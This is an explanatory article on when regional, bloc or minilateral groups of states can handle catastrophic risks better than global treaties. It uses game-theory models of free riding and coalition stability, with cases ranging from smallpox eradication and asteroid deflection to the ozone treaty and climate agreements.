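# Regional, bloc and global cooperation on catastrophic risk: when is a smaller group the better route?

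## What do regional, bloc and global cooperation mean, and what counts as success?

Regional, bloc and global cooperation are ways for governments to act together against a danger that none of them can remove alone. A government can negotiate with every other state at once, usually through the United Nations or one of its agencies, or it can start with a smaller group, such as its neighbours, its allies or the few states whose conduct matters most for the problem. Governments have tried both routes against pollution, nuclear weapons and epidemics, and are now trying both with advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The choice affects whether they reach an agreement and how much that agreement reduces the danger, and what helps with one can hurt the other.

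### Catastrophic risk

Researchers use very different thresholds for a global catastrophe. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024), which maps the treaties and organisations that deal with global catastrophic risks, defines them as those that could plausibly kill at least 10% of the world's population, now more than 800 million people. In their 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković set the threshold at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, according to a review by Baum (2009). A bad influenza pandemic could meet the lower threshold but fall well short of the higher one.

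No disaster since 1945 has come near the stricter threshold, so evidence about which agreements work comes from smaller harms, such as air pollution and regional epidemics, or from efforts to prevent a catastrophe that has not happened, such as nuclear war.

These risks cross borders for mostly physical reasons. Pathogens travel with people and animals. Rhodes and Kemp note that an asteroid more than a kilometre wide could cool the whole planet, and smoke from a large nuclear war could also cool countries that took no part in it. An AI system can act over the internet on computers in a country whose government had no say in how a company built the system. A country needs the cooperation of more governments for some risks than for others, because safety sometimes depends on everyone's combined effort and sometimes on the weakest or strongest single effort.

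### Kinds of group

Cooperating groups differ in size and in how they choose their members, usually by geography, political alignment or capability.

| Kind | Who belongs | Size | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional agreement | Neighbouring states; nobody outside the region may join | A few to several dozen | The 1967 treaty against nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean |
| Bloc | A standing group that shares an alliance, a common market or a political alignment, whether or not its members are neighbours | A few to several dozen | NATO |
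| Minilateral agreement | A few states whose participation matters most to the problem | Often under twenty | Arms control between the largest nuclear powers |
| Global agreement | All states, with the aim of binding nearly all of them | Up to nearly 200 | The Chemical Weapons Convention |

A club gives its members a benefit that it can withhold from outsiders, such as market access. A group can be a club however its members came together, so the term overlaps with the other labels. The European Union, for example, is both a club and a bloc with a regional limit on membership.

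Asteroid planning is an example of selecting members by capability. A state can take part in the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group only if it can contribute to a space mission. The group's work feeds into the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, which any UN member may join and which had 92 members when Rhodes and Kemp counted. They judged that this arrangement handles technical and preventive work well, but worried about what would happen if a major partner withdrew.

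Choosing members by political alignment has worked less well for cyber warfare. Only NATO members had endorsed the Tallinn Manual, a non-binding guide to how international law applies to cyber warfare. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a bloc that includes China and Russia, had an information-security agreement among six states, but the agreement failed to win enough support in the UN General Assembly. The rival groups therefore had separate texts, and no agreement bound them to each other.

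### How an agreement comes to bind

The only legal difference between a regional and a global treaty can be a clause on who may sign. The stages that follow are much the same for both, and the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), a guide for governments, covers most of them.

Governments negotiate a text and then adopt it, which settles the wording but binds nobody. They can adopt it by consensus, meaning that no delegation formally objects, or by a vote with a set majority. Consensus lets one determined government hold up the rest, whereas a majority can go ahead without the objectors, who may then decline to join.

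The World Health Organization (WHO) used both voting and consensus for its Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after more than three years of talks. Delegations approved the text by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and the full assembly adopted it by consensus the next day. IISD, an institute that follows UN negotiations, lists Italy, Poland, Iran, Israel and Russia among the abstainers.

Signature normally comes next. A state that signs subject to ratification does not yet have to carry out the treaty, but it must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. To ratify, the government obtains any approval its constitution requires, passes any laws it needs, and deposits a formal document with the treaty's custodian, generally with no deadline. A state that did not sign can often accede instead, which has the same legal effect as signing and ratifying but takes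 one step.

Even then the treaty may not take effect, because its drafters also set the condition for its entry into force, when it becomes legally binding. The founding treaty of the International Criminal Court needed 60 ratifications, from any states. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by every state listed in its annex, so any one of them can block it, and thirty years later it is still not in force.

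Drafters have found compromises between these extremes. The 2010 cocoa agreement could take effect provisionally once at least five exporting countries with 80% of listed exports, and importing countries with 60% of listed imports, had joined or promised to apply it. This let countries with most of the listed trade start without waiting for everyone else.

The Pandemic Agreement cannot open for signature until governments finish an annex on how countries share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens and who gets the resulting vaccines. Richer countries want fast sharing and have resisted enforceable contracts for the companies that use the material, the Hindustan Times reported in *WHO's pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing*. Developing countries object that they would be handing over data with no guarantee of vaccines in return. Members now hope to submit a finished annex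 to the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

Once a treaty is in force, its parties need verification, a way to check that the others comply. This can range from written reports to factory inspections. They also need a way to deal with violations. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, postponed the detailed procedure for handling violations and adopted it in 1992.

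Amending a treaty often means repeating much of the process that created it. Under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, three quarters of the parties had to accept an amendment before it took effect, and it then bound only those that had accepted it. Some treaties have a quicker rule, under which a change takes effect after a fixed period unless a party objects.

### Free riding

Legal force does not remove the temptation to let others do the work. Free riding means enjoying the protection that others pay for without contributing. Suppose that countries A and B share a border and a cattle disease that might one day spread to people. Either country can run a monitoring programme for $6 million a year. Each programme prevents outbreaks on both sides of the border, and so saves each country $4 million a year, whoever pays for it. The net results, in millions of dollars a year, are these:

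| | B pays | B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | A gains 2, B gains 2 | A loses 2, B gains 4 |
| A does not pay | A gains 4, B loses 2 | Neither gains anything |

Country A does better by not paying, whatever B does. If B pays, A gains $4 million a year by not paying, compared with $2 million by paying. If B does not pay, A would lose $2 million a year by paying alone. B faces the same payoffs, so neither country pays, and each forgoes the $2 million a year it would have gained if both had paid.

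A promise alone is not enough, because each country still gains by breaking it. Each needs a way to check that the other is contributing and a reason to keep contributing itself. A could, for example, threaten to stop its programme as soon as B stops. That threat may be enough between two countries that expect to deal with each other for years. Among 190 it is poorly targeted, because a government that stops its own programme to punish one free rider also harms every country that contributed. This is one reason the number of countries matters so much in formal models of treaties. Rhodes and Kemp found that international law covers climate change and nuclear weapons, but usually without clear enforcement, and that its institutions have largely failed to solve the underlying problem of free riding.

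### Feasible and effective

An agreement is feasible if governments can conclude it, bring it into force and keep it. It is effective if it makes the risk lower than it would otherwise have been. People who argue about the right size for a group often consider only one of these.

Suppose six neighbouring states ban experiments to make viruses more contagious. Their parliaments ratify the ban within a year and all six still keep it a decade later, so the agreement was highly feasible. But only one of the six ever had a laboratory capable of such work, and the company that ran it has moved it to a seventh state with laxer rules. This movement of a restricted activity from members to non-members is called leakage. The chance of a laboratory escape is about the same as before the ban, and may be slightly higher.

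Now suppose diplomats draft a worldwide ban with surprise inspections. The ban would greatly reduce the risk if it came into force, but it never does because the governments with the largest laboratories will not admit the inspectors.

Two global weapons agreements come fairly close to a controlled comparison. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an organisation with around 500 staff and a yearly budget of about €70 million, and inspection is one of its core tasks. The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention has a support unit of three people and no verification regime. Governments tried to negotiate one, but the attempt failed in the early 2000s.

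Rhodes and Kemp call this a significant weakness, because the same equipment and materials can be used for both peaceful and hostile biology. They also report that the norm against biological weapons remains strong. A norm may well restrain governments even without inspections. The biological treaty is clearly feasible, but its effect is much harder to judge. Both treaties are open to the whole world, so wide membership evidently neither guarantees serious inspection nor rules it out.

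Effectiveness is generally the harder of the two to establish. Anyone can look up whether a treaty is in force, but judging whether it lowered a risk requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. Even perfect compliance may only mean that the members promised what they were going to do anyway. For disasters that come once a century or never, a decade without one proves little. Researchers tend to rely instead on things they can count, such as tonnes of a pollutant or the time between an outbreak and the alarm.

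### Why the choice of scale is in dispute now

The argument for smaller groups is old, but trouble in the global system has strengthened it. The World Economic Forum's *The Global Cooperation Barometer 2026* (2026) tracks 41 measures of cooperation between countries. The overall level held steady, but the measures tied to global institutions dropped. Between 2019 and the end of 2024, peacekeeping activity, multilateral resolutions and health aid each fell by more than 20%. Smaller coalitions kept cooperation going in other areas. For example, fourteen economies launched a partnership on investment and trade in September 2025.

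In *What is 'minilateralism' and why is it on the rise?*, the World Economic Forum calls this pattern minilateralism and argues for it largely on the basis of speed. Its example is I2U2, a partnership of India, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and the United States whose leaders held their first summit less than a year after it was formed. The Forum uses the word loosely, applying it to coalitions of companies as well as states.

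This evidence is weaker for catastrophic risk than it looks. An early summit shows that four leaders could meet, but not whether any danger shrank. The Forum's *The new shape of global cooperation* (2026) lists digital services, foreign investment and climate finance among the rising measures. These are mostly fields in which each participant profits directly. In peace and security, the domain closest to war and weapons, every measure has fallen below its pre-pandemic level.

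Defenders of global institutions argue first that these institutions reach further than regional ones. The High Seas Treaty, which entered into force in January 2026 after two decades of negotiation, protects the two thirds of the ocean that lie beyond national jurisdiction, and no single region could write rules for that whole area. Defenders also argue that global agreements have more legitimacy, because governments that took part in the talks have less reason to see the rules as imposed by others. Finally, if every state joins, a restricted activity cannot move to a non-member. The Forum itself accepts that small groups cannot replace universal bodies for universal problems, and warns that having many coalitions could produce conflicting agreements.

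Agreements open to all states are rarely joined by all of them. The Forum reported in January 2026 that the United States, the world's largest economy, was outside both the Pandemic Agreement and the new UN convention against cybercrime.

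## Why should fewer countries find it easier to agree?

The argument for small groups involves both how many governments negotiate and how many countries share the danger. Ten neighbouring countries can decide to negotiate without anyone else, but if the danger is a pandemic, more than 190 countries still share it, and the other 180 or so can free ride. Some arguments for small groups need only a small number of negotiators, while others work only if few countries share the danger.

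### Shares of the benefit

The economist Mancur Olson made the classic case in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), a book mostly about groups inside a country, such as trade unions and business lobbies. He argued that each member of a group compares the cost of contributing with its own share of the benefit, and that this share usually shrinks as the group grows. Suppose a flood-warning system costs $100 million and would prevent $1 billion of damage. If five countries share the benefit equally, each saves $200 million, so any one of them would gain even if it paid for the whole system. If fifty countries share it equally, each saves $20 million, and none would pay for the system alone.

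The result changes if the countries face unequal shares of the damage. If one of the fifty stood to suffer 30% of it, the system would save that country $300 million, so it would gain even by building the system alone, and the other forty-nine could free ride. Olson expected large members to carry more than their share of the cost in this way. A group's make-up can therefore matter as much as its size.

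Olson's argument works best where countries divide a fixed benefit. Many catastrophic risks are different, because one country's safety from an asteroid takes nothing away from the others. Leaving other countries out of the talks also doesn't give a region's members a larger share of a worldwide benefit. His reasoning therefore favours small groups mainly for regional dangers, such as pollution in a sea bordered by six countries.

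### Detecting and punishing defection

The political scientist Kenneth Oye edited *Cooperation under Anarchy* (1986), a collection of essays on how states cooperate with no government above them. He argued there that as the number of states rises, it becomes harder to tell who has broken a promise, more likely that at least one of them will break one, and harder to organise punishment.

Suppose two countries share a lake and agree to limit their catch. If one keeps to its limit and the fish stock still falls, that country has good reason to suspect the other. If twenty countries share the lake, any of the other nineteen could be responsible. Even if everyone knows who overfished, punishing that country burdens whoever does it, so each government would rather leave it to another.

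Oye also saw that shrinking the group has a price. Cooperation becomes more likely, but there is usually less to gain from it.

A central inspectorate can do much of the work of detecting violations for a large membership, as the one for chemical weapons does. So this argument for small groups is strongest where no such body exists or governments refuse to admit its inspectors. The argument also applies only to governments that have signed an agreement, since one that never signed has no promise to break and better monitoring does nothing to make it join.

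### The cost of bargaining

The European Union's 27 members form 351 pairs, and the 193 members of the United Nations form 18,528. The UN therefore has about seven times as many members as the EU but more than fifty times as many pairs. The two governments in any pair may want incompatible things, so the work of finding a text that suits everyone can grow much faster than the membership.

When every government must consent, one objection can block a deal, which makes agreement harder still in a large group. If each government independently has a 1% chance of an objection that no compromise can remove, the chance of no such objection is about 76% among 27 governments and about 14% among 193. Real objections tend to cluster, which improves the odds somewhat. Drafters can also let objectors stay out, but the agreement is then no longer global.

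Members of a small group may also have more similar aims, especially if they are neighbours. In the *Foreign Affairs* essay *How Multilateralism Can Survive*, Herz and Ho (2026) argue that regional organisations are closer to the source of a problem and can diagnose it faster and more accurately. Such organisations can also fit general principles to local conditions, and they have fewer members who might veto a proposal. One of the essay's examples is the agency that Brazil and Argentina set up in 1991 to oversee each other's civilian nuclear programmes together with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate.

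Neighbours do not always have similar interests, however, and border disputes are usually between neighbours. In two regional groups, quarrels between members outweighed the advantage of having few pairs of countries. The South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation has only eight members, yet Herz and Ho report that it rarely meets and that its members avoid contentious topics when it does. The twelve members of the Union of South American Nations failed to elect a new secretary-general after 2017, and several important members left.

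Large groups can reduce the amount of bargaining they need. In *Multilateralism with Small and Large Numbers* (1992), the political scientist Miles Kahler argued that governments can manage a large membership through delegation and negotiating groups. For example, they can leave the drafting to a committee, or agree on a common position with like-minded states and send one spokesperson to the main talks. If 193 states form ten groups of nearly equal size, the ten spokespeople form only 45 pairs. Adding the pairs inside the groups brings the total to about 1,800, roughly a tenth of the 18,528 pairs among 193 states negotiating separately.

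Negotiating through spokespersons is a good way to reduce bargaining costs, although a spokesperson still has to persuade the group to accept the result, and a committee cannot make anyone sign the text it writes. The approach may work less well now than it did in 1992. Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists multilateralism with large numbers of countries among the long-standing problems of global institutions and describes a crisis of effectiveness in global forums. It names devolution to regional institutions as one way a new order might emerge.

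### Who joins and who stays out

Olson supported his claim about small groups with an intuitive argument but no formal proof. Barrett (1997) supplied one in *A Theory of International Cooperation*. He distinguished breaking a treaty from never joining it, which earlier writers had often conflated, and found that countries' failure to join can defeat cooperation even if every member complies.

A simple version of his participation game shows why. Each country either acts or does nothing. Acting costs a country c and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of b. Since b is smaller than c, no country gains by acting alone. If z countries act, a country that does nothing receives bz, and a country that acts receives bz − c.

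Countries first decide whether to join a coalition. The members then jointly choose whatever is best for them as a group. Each outsider decides separately and does nothing, as in the cattle-disease example.

Each member of a coalition of k countries gains kb − c if the coalition acts and nothing if it does not, so the coalition acts only if k is at least c/b. If c is 10 and b is 4, then c/b is 2.5, and a coalition needs at least three members to act. When three countries act, every country in the world receives 12. Each member gains 2 after subtracting c, while each outsider keeps all 12.

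Outsiders do much better than members of this coalition, but the agreement is still self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. If one member left, the remaining two would each receive 8 from their joint efforts and pay 10, so they would stop, and the country that left would end up with nothing instead of 2. If an outsider joined, it would receive 16 but pay 10, leaving it with 6 instead of 12.

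A coalition with more than three members is unstable. If there are four, any one of them can leave knowing that the other three will carry on, and the country that leaves saves 10 and loses only 4. The same holds for five members or fifty, so members keep leaving until three remain.

Three is the stable number however many countries share the problem, so the coalition's achievement depends on how many others there are:

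| Countries sharing the problem | Total gain when three act | Total gain if all act | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| 5 | 30 | 50 | 60% |
| 10 | 90 | 300 | 30% |
| 100 | 1,170 | 39,000 | 3% |
| 193 | 2,286 | 147,066 | 1.6% |

With 100 countries, universal action would give each country a benefit of 390. The stable coalition has only three members, which receive 2 each, while the other 97 countries receive 12 each. This agreement is feasible and helps its members, but it leaves 97% of the possible benefit unclaimed. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, had used two earlier models to reach the same conclusion, that treaties can do little to improve matters when many countries share the resource.

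In this game, a small group is easier to hold together, but negotiating in one does not stop free riding. A treaty among three countries gives them the full benefit of cooperation over a lake that only they share, but very little of that benefit over the atmosphere, which they share with 190 others.

A treaty that takes effect only if all 100 countries ratify it would prevent free riding if the others were willing to abandon it when one country refused, but they would not want to. The remaining 99 could still gain 386 each by going ahead, compared with nothing if they gave up. The country that refused would then receive 396, more than the 390 it would get by joining, so a government that expects this has no reason to join.

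Treaties commonly set a minimum number of ratifications. Barrett notes that final membership usually exceeds that minimum, and concludes that the clause mostly reassures governments that enough others will join. It probably does little to deter free riders.

The model cannot predict which countries will join and bear the burden, because it treats them all as identical. If countries choose one after another, the first to choose stay out and the last have to join. So each government has a reason to announce early and convincingly that it will not join.

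### When are three countries too many?

Governments deal with each other year after year, which gives them more ways to punish a country that defects. The folk theorem in game theory holds that any number of patient players can sustain cooperation if they repeat a game indefinitely. For example, they could all agree to cooperate until somebody defects and then never to cooperate again. No patient country would defect first, because it would lose all future cooperation. The theorem by itself therefore doesn't explain why two countries would cooperate more securely than 193.

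Barrett objected that governments can always renegotiate. Suppose that one of 100 countries defects. The other 99 have threatened to stop cooperating forever, but all of them would now be better off dropping the threat and starting again. The defector knows this, so a punishment is credible only if the countries that carry it out prefer it, as a group, to forgiveness.

He therefore looked for a milder punishment that they would be willing to carry out. Under the strategy he chose, Getting-Even, a country that has defected for a year must then act alone for a year while the others do nothing and still benefit. In the worked example, each of the others receives 4 during that year. If they instead forgave the defector and everyone resumed cooperating immediately, each would receive 4N − 10, where N is the number of countries. With three countries that is 2, so they prefer to carry out the punishment.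 With four it is 6, so they would rather forgive, which again makes three countries the limit.

In general, all N countries can sustain cooperation only if N is no larger than (b + c)/d, where d is the benefit a country gets from each participant when it also takes part. In the simple case d equals b, but d is larger than b if cooperation is worth more to the countries that join in.

In Barrett's examples, at most two countries can sustain full cooperation when b and d are 3 and c is 4, but up to 150 can when b and d are 1 and c is 149. The world had roughly 150 countries in the mid-1980s. Barrett adds that for some problems even 200 would count as few.

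The ratio of cost to benefit decides which case applies, and unfortunately large groups can cooperate most easily where they gain least from it. When 150 countries cooperate in the second example, each bears a cost of 149 and receives 150, a net gain of 1. In the first example, universal action by 150 countries would give each of them 446, yet only two can be relied on to act. Where action costs little and is very valuable, the other countries would lose too much by suspending it to punish a defector, so their threat to do so is not credible. Where the benefit barely exceeds the cost, they would lose almost nothing by stopping, so even a very large group can make a credible threat.

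Barrett argued that the Montreal Protocol fits his theory, even though nearly every country has joined it and it is phasing out the worst ozone-depleting chemicals. A ban on these chemicals was worth so much compared with its cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted. The treaty still had to bring in poorer countries and prevent leakage, so it restricted trade with outsiders. But it added little to the countries' separate efforts, relative to the full value of protecting the ozone layer.

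These results come from a deliberately simple model in which all countries are identical and the only question is whether full cooperation survives. Other assumptions produce larger coalitions. *The case of two self-enforcing international agreements for environmental protection* (Osmani and Tol, 2006) reviews this work and lists several such assumptions, including payments from countries that gain a lot to those that gain little, and governments that foresee how others will react if they leave. In some models from another branch of game theory, a treaty among all countries is stable if the payments are large enough. The pessimistic result is therefore better read as describing what happens when countries cannot reward members or exclude outsiders.

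### One global treaty or two regional ones

If a stable treaty attracts only a few countries, several treaties might attract more. Asheim, Froyn and colleagues (2006), in *Regional versus global cooperation for climate control*, tested this with a repeated game that divided identical countries into two regions and let each country sign only its own region's treaty. Like Barrett, they required punishments that no country would want to renegotiate. Two treaties kept more countries cooperating than a single global one, and could leave some countries better off and none worse off.

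In the worked example, 100 countries are divided into two regions, and three countries in each region form a coalition. Six countries act, and every country receives 24. The original three members gain 14 each instead of 2. The three new members also gain 14, up from 12 as free riders, and the remaining outsiders gain 24 instead of 12. If one member leaves, the other two in its region stop acting, whatever the other region does. Each regional treaty therefore depends on all three of its members, whereas a global treaty would survive without a fourth, fifth or sixth member.

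Taken literally, the arithmetic implies that the best arrangement is 33 treaties with three members each, so that 99 of the 100 countries act. This result deserves some suspicion because it requires every group to shut down its programme when one member leaves, and never to recruit a replacement from another group.

Osmani and Tol used a different model and got a more mixed answer. In their model, countries choose how much pollution to abate, and each extra unit of abatement costs more and does less good than the one before. One coalition chooses first, a second responds, and the countries outside both choose last. They calculated which coalitions would be stable for particular numerical values.

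With ten countries and expensive abatement, only two countries join a single treaty. If there are two treaties, three countries join one and two join the other. Having the second treaty raises total abatement by 34%, from 16.1 units to 21.6, and total welfare by 26%. This is a large improvement, but from a poor starting point, since the model's formulas give 14.3 units of abatement with no treaty and 62.5 if all ten countries cooperated.

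A second treaty helps less as the number of countries grows. With 20 countries it raises abatement by about 18%, and with 100 countries by only about 1%. Where abatement is cheap, a second treaty can do slight harm. In one such case with ten countries, the members of the second coalition abated less than the countries outside both treaties, and total abatement and welfare both fell by a fraction of a percent.

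A summary of the work on VoxEU, a website where economists explain their research, compares coalitions among 100 countries with coalitions among ten. If a few of 100 countries form a coalition, almost 100 remain outside it, and a second small coalition would include only a small fraction of those. Among ten countries, two small coalitions can include most of them. Several treaties would therefore help with regional problems such as acid rain, but hardly at all with a global one such as climate change. Negotiating with only the twenty or so largest emitters might still help, because emissions would fall even if the talks split into two or three rival treaties.

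Osmani and Tol present their findings as support for Asheim and colleagues. The two papers agree for small numbers of countries but reach different conclusions for large numbers. Hagen and Eisenack (2014), in *International environmental agreements with asymmetric countries*, found that in their own model the effect of having two treaties instead of one depends on whether each extra country that acts brings as much benefit as the one before. If it does, one coalition's efforts give the other no reason to do less, and two treaties produce more abatement than one. Asheim and colleagues make the same assumption, but Hagen and Eisenack left open how much of the earlier paper's favourable result comes from it.

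If each extra unit of abatement brings less benefit than the last, one coalition's efforts reduce what the other can gain by acting. In Hagen and Eisenack's model, where the cost of acting is the same for every country, this usually leads one coalition to do nothing and free ride on the other. They call this a pseudo-agreement. Total abatement is then the same as with a single treaty. Osmani and Tol also assume falling benefits, but in their model the first units of abatement are very cheap, so both coalitions do at least something.

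Whether each further measure brings as much benefit as the last depends on the danger. If closing each unsafe laboratory removes about the same amount of risk, a second regional treaty should reduce the risk further. But if the first few disease-monitoring stations would catch most outbreaks, a second group of countries may reasonably decide that the first group's stations are enough.

### Breadth and depth

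A small group might also promise more. Economists and political scientists often describe treaties as either broad and shallow or narrow and deep, where depth means how far members change their behaviour. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, proposed avoiding this choice by starting with the states most willing to cooperate and admitting others as they become more willing. They compared this idea with the history of the European Union and of twenty environmental agreements.

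Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, restates their reasoning with eleven countries that pollute the same body of water. The countries are numbered from 1, which wants the strictest limit, to 11, which wants the loosest. Members vote on one limit for all of them, and the middle country's preferred limit wins. That is country 6's limit if all eleven belong, but country 3's much stricter limit if only countries 1 to 5 belong. The smaller group reaches a deeper agreement but gives up any cooperation from the other six.

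Gilligan replies that the trade-off arises only when a treaty sets one limit for everyone, which many treaties do not. The Kyoto Protocol gave countries different emission targets, and the Montreal Protocol did not require them all to pollute at the same level. If a reluctant country can join on easier terms, the others need not lower their ambitions to let it in. Leaving it out then only deprives the group of whatever that country would have contributed.

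He built a bargaining model to check this. In the model, one state proposes a treaty that names the states it invites and sets a separate policy for each. If any of them refuses, another state makes the next proposal. The trade-off between breadth and depth disappeared, and broader agreements could even be deeper than narrow ones.

Gilligan also points to important agreements that began with many members. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that lowered tariffs, started with 23 members, about 60% of the world's market economies, including some of the most protectionist. The International Monetary Fund started with 39 members, or about 89% of market economies. When the Montreal Protocol came into force in 1989, its 29 member states and the European Community accounted for 82% of world consumption of chlorofluorocarbons, the main chemicals it covered.

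Gilligan's objection is weaker when a treaty bans something. States can have different emission targets fairly easily, but a ban on nuclear tests or on experiments to make viruses more contagious is much less useful if some members are allowed to continue. Members have to agree on one definition of the forbidden activity, and a reluctant state can hold out for a narrower one. Gilligan accepts that the trade-off may appear where members adopt a single policy, as the European Union did with its currency.

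An agreement that starts out both broad and deep, as Gilligan says GATT did, may still lose depth as it admits more members. In *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, Bearce and Eldredge used statistical models of trade between pairs of countries to study GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization. They found that both did less to promote trade as their membership grew. The working paper of the same title focuses on consensus decision-making, under which each new member can object. However, depth is unusually easy to measure in trade, and the countries that joined late may have had less trade to gain for reasons unrelated to the number of members.

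## Which dangers can a group reduce without the rest of the world?

What a partial coalition can achieve depends on how countries' efforts combine. In Barrett's participation game, each country that acts makes every country safer by the same amount, but many dangers work differently. One country's spacecraft may be enough to deflect an asteroid, while a single neglected outbreak can reinfect a continent that had got rid of a disease.

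### Sum, weakest link and best shot

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes three ways that separate efforts can combine. In an aggregate-effort problem, safety depends on the sum of all efforts, which is what economists had traditionally assumed. In a weakest-link problem, it depends on the smallest effort. In a best-shot problem, it depends on the largest single effort, as when several teams look for a cure and only one has to find it.

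Barrett's *Why cooperate?*, a 2007 book on goods that benefit the whole world, has a chapter on each type. He wrote that single best efforts "can be supplied unilaterally or minilaterally", while weakest links "depend on the states that contribute the least".

Suppose five countries can each make an effort between 0 and 100, and each starts at 10. Three sign an agreement and raise their efforts to 90, while the two outsiders stay at 10.

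| | Sum of efforts (out of 500) | Smallest effort | Largest effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agreement | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| After the agreement | 290 | 10 | 90 |
| After the agreement, with leakage | 230 | −20 | 90 |

If safety depends on total effort, the agreement raises that total from 10% to 58% of what is possible. If safety depends on the largest single effort, the three members do nearly as well as all five could. But if it depends on the smallest effort, the agreement achieves nothing, even if every member fully complies.

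The last row shows what happens if some of the danger moves to countries outside the agreement. Suppose each country would run 100 hazardous plants without restraint, and each unit of effort closes one plant. The agreement makes the three members close 80 more plants each, or 240 in total. If a quarter of those reopen in the two outside countries, each outsider gains 30 plants and now has 120. Its net effort is −20, because it runs 20 more plants than it would without restraint. Total effort falls from 290 to 230, which is still far better than the original 50. In a weakest-link problem, however, this leakage leaves the world worse off than it was before the agreement. Best-shot problems rarely suffer from leakage, because they usually call for building something rather than giving something up.

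The temptation to free ride also depends on the type of problem. Hirshleifer found that countries or individuals acting separately still provide too little in a weakest-link problem, but that the shortfall tends to be much smaller than when efforts add up. In a best-shot problem it tends to be larger. If all five countries in a weakest-link problem make an effort of 90 and one drops to 10, everyone's safety falls to 10, including its own, so it gains little by cutting back. Mistrust is the greater worry, because a country that expects another to stay at 10 would waste any effort of its own above 10. In a best-shot problem, once one country reaches 90 the others add nothing by trying, so each has a reason to wait for somebody else.

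*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested these predictions with people who chose one after another, and the results strongly confirmed the predictions. A small group can therefore most easily handle the dangers that its members have most reason to leave to each other.

### Deflecting an asteroid

Suppose a deflection mission costs $50 billion and would spare each of five countries an expected loss of $20 billion. No country would pay for it alone, but any three would together avoid $60 billion in expected losses, so they could act without the other two. If an asteroid were certain to hit, a single large country would probably gain enough to pay for the whole mission. In a review of Barrett's book, Anomaly (2009) notes that free riding would still tend to keep spending too low.

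Space agencies have tested the technique once. On 26 September 2022 NASA, the US space agency, crashed its DART spacecraft at more than 22,000 km/h into Dimorphos, a 151-metre asteroid that orbits a larger one and poses no threat to Earth. The crash cut 33 minutes from an orbit that had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes. Lea (2026), in *Hera probe gets 1st good look at asteroid system*, puts the change in speed at about 2.7 millimetres per second. Leaving gravity aside, a change of that size would shift an asteroid's position by about 85 kilometres in a year. The Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometres, so a push this small would have to come many years before the asteroid was due to hit.

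The European Space Agency (ESA) sent a second spacecraft, Hera, to examine the asteroid after the crash, and presented the first findings on 25 November 2026. DART left a crater the size of a stadium, according to ESA's *Hera reveals stadium-sized asteroid crater from spacecraft impact* (2026). IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026) reports that the crater spans the full width of the asteroid, that the asteroid is now tumbling chaotically, and that hundreds of boulders orbit the pair. ESA plans to bring Hera within 13 kilometres in December and release two shoebox-sized satellites in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *New images reveal crater on asteroid struck by DART spacecraft* (2026). The team still has to determine the mass of Dimorphos to work out how much momentum the crash transferred and how other asteroids might respond.

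The evidence comes from one test on one small asteroid, Dimorphos. A body a kilometre wide, large enough to cool the whole planet, would have nearly 300 times its mass at the same density. The politics were easier, since the project didn't need the agreement of 190 countries. NASA carried out the crash, ESA is following up with its Hera mission, and Japan's space agency supplied one of Hera's cameras. Germany alone contributed about €130 million, roughly 37% of Hera's funding, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026). Olson would have expected a large member to contribute that heavily.

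Countries outside the group might still want a say in a real emergency, because a mission that deflected an asteroid too little to miss Earth could move the point of impact from one country to another.

### Eradicating smallpox

A region could eliminate smallpox, because the virus spread only between people and vaccination worked well, but it couldn't stop the virus from returning. Yugoslavia had gone about four decades without a case when a pilgrim brought the virus home in 1972. The outbreak infected 175 people and killed 35, and the government vaccinated some 18 million. Regional elimination saved many lives, but as long as the virus survived in one country, all the others had to keep vaccinating or accept the risk of an outbreak.

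The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, after a worldwide campaign run by the WHO. Barrett estimated that the benefits of eradication were about 159 times the cost. The campaign needed every country, and it succeeded with the support of both the United States and the Soviet Union, which were rivals in almost everything else.

Hirshleifer's reasoning helps explain this. Every country wanted smallpox gone, and none gained an advantage by keeping it. Some countries lacked money and health workers, which a small group can help provide. In the worked example, the three members would gain nothing by raising their own efforts from 90 to 100. If they instead spent those 30 units helping the two outsiders, each outsider would rise from 10 to 25, and so would the safety of all five. Anomaly concludes more broadly that weakest-link problems give each country a reason to support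 the development and stability of all the others, since a failed state can undo everyone's work.

A group of donors can therefore pay for much of a weakest-link programme, though the work still has to reach every country. Limiting an epidemic is a less demanding goal than eradication, and regional bodies can do a lot to help, for example by buying vaccines together.

### Cutting greenhouse gases

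A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount wherever it comes from, so any country's emission cuts help. Anomaly points out that the world could limit climate change without Monaco or Montenegro, whose emissions are too small to matter much. A coalition's contribution depends on its share of world emissions. If countries with 60% of the world's emissions halve them, world emissions fall by 30%. If emissions then rise elsewhere by a fifth of that reduction, world emissions fall by 24%.

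Leakage can happen even if no factory moves. When members burn less oil and coal, world prices fall and outsiders may burn more.

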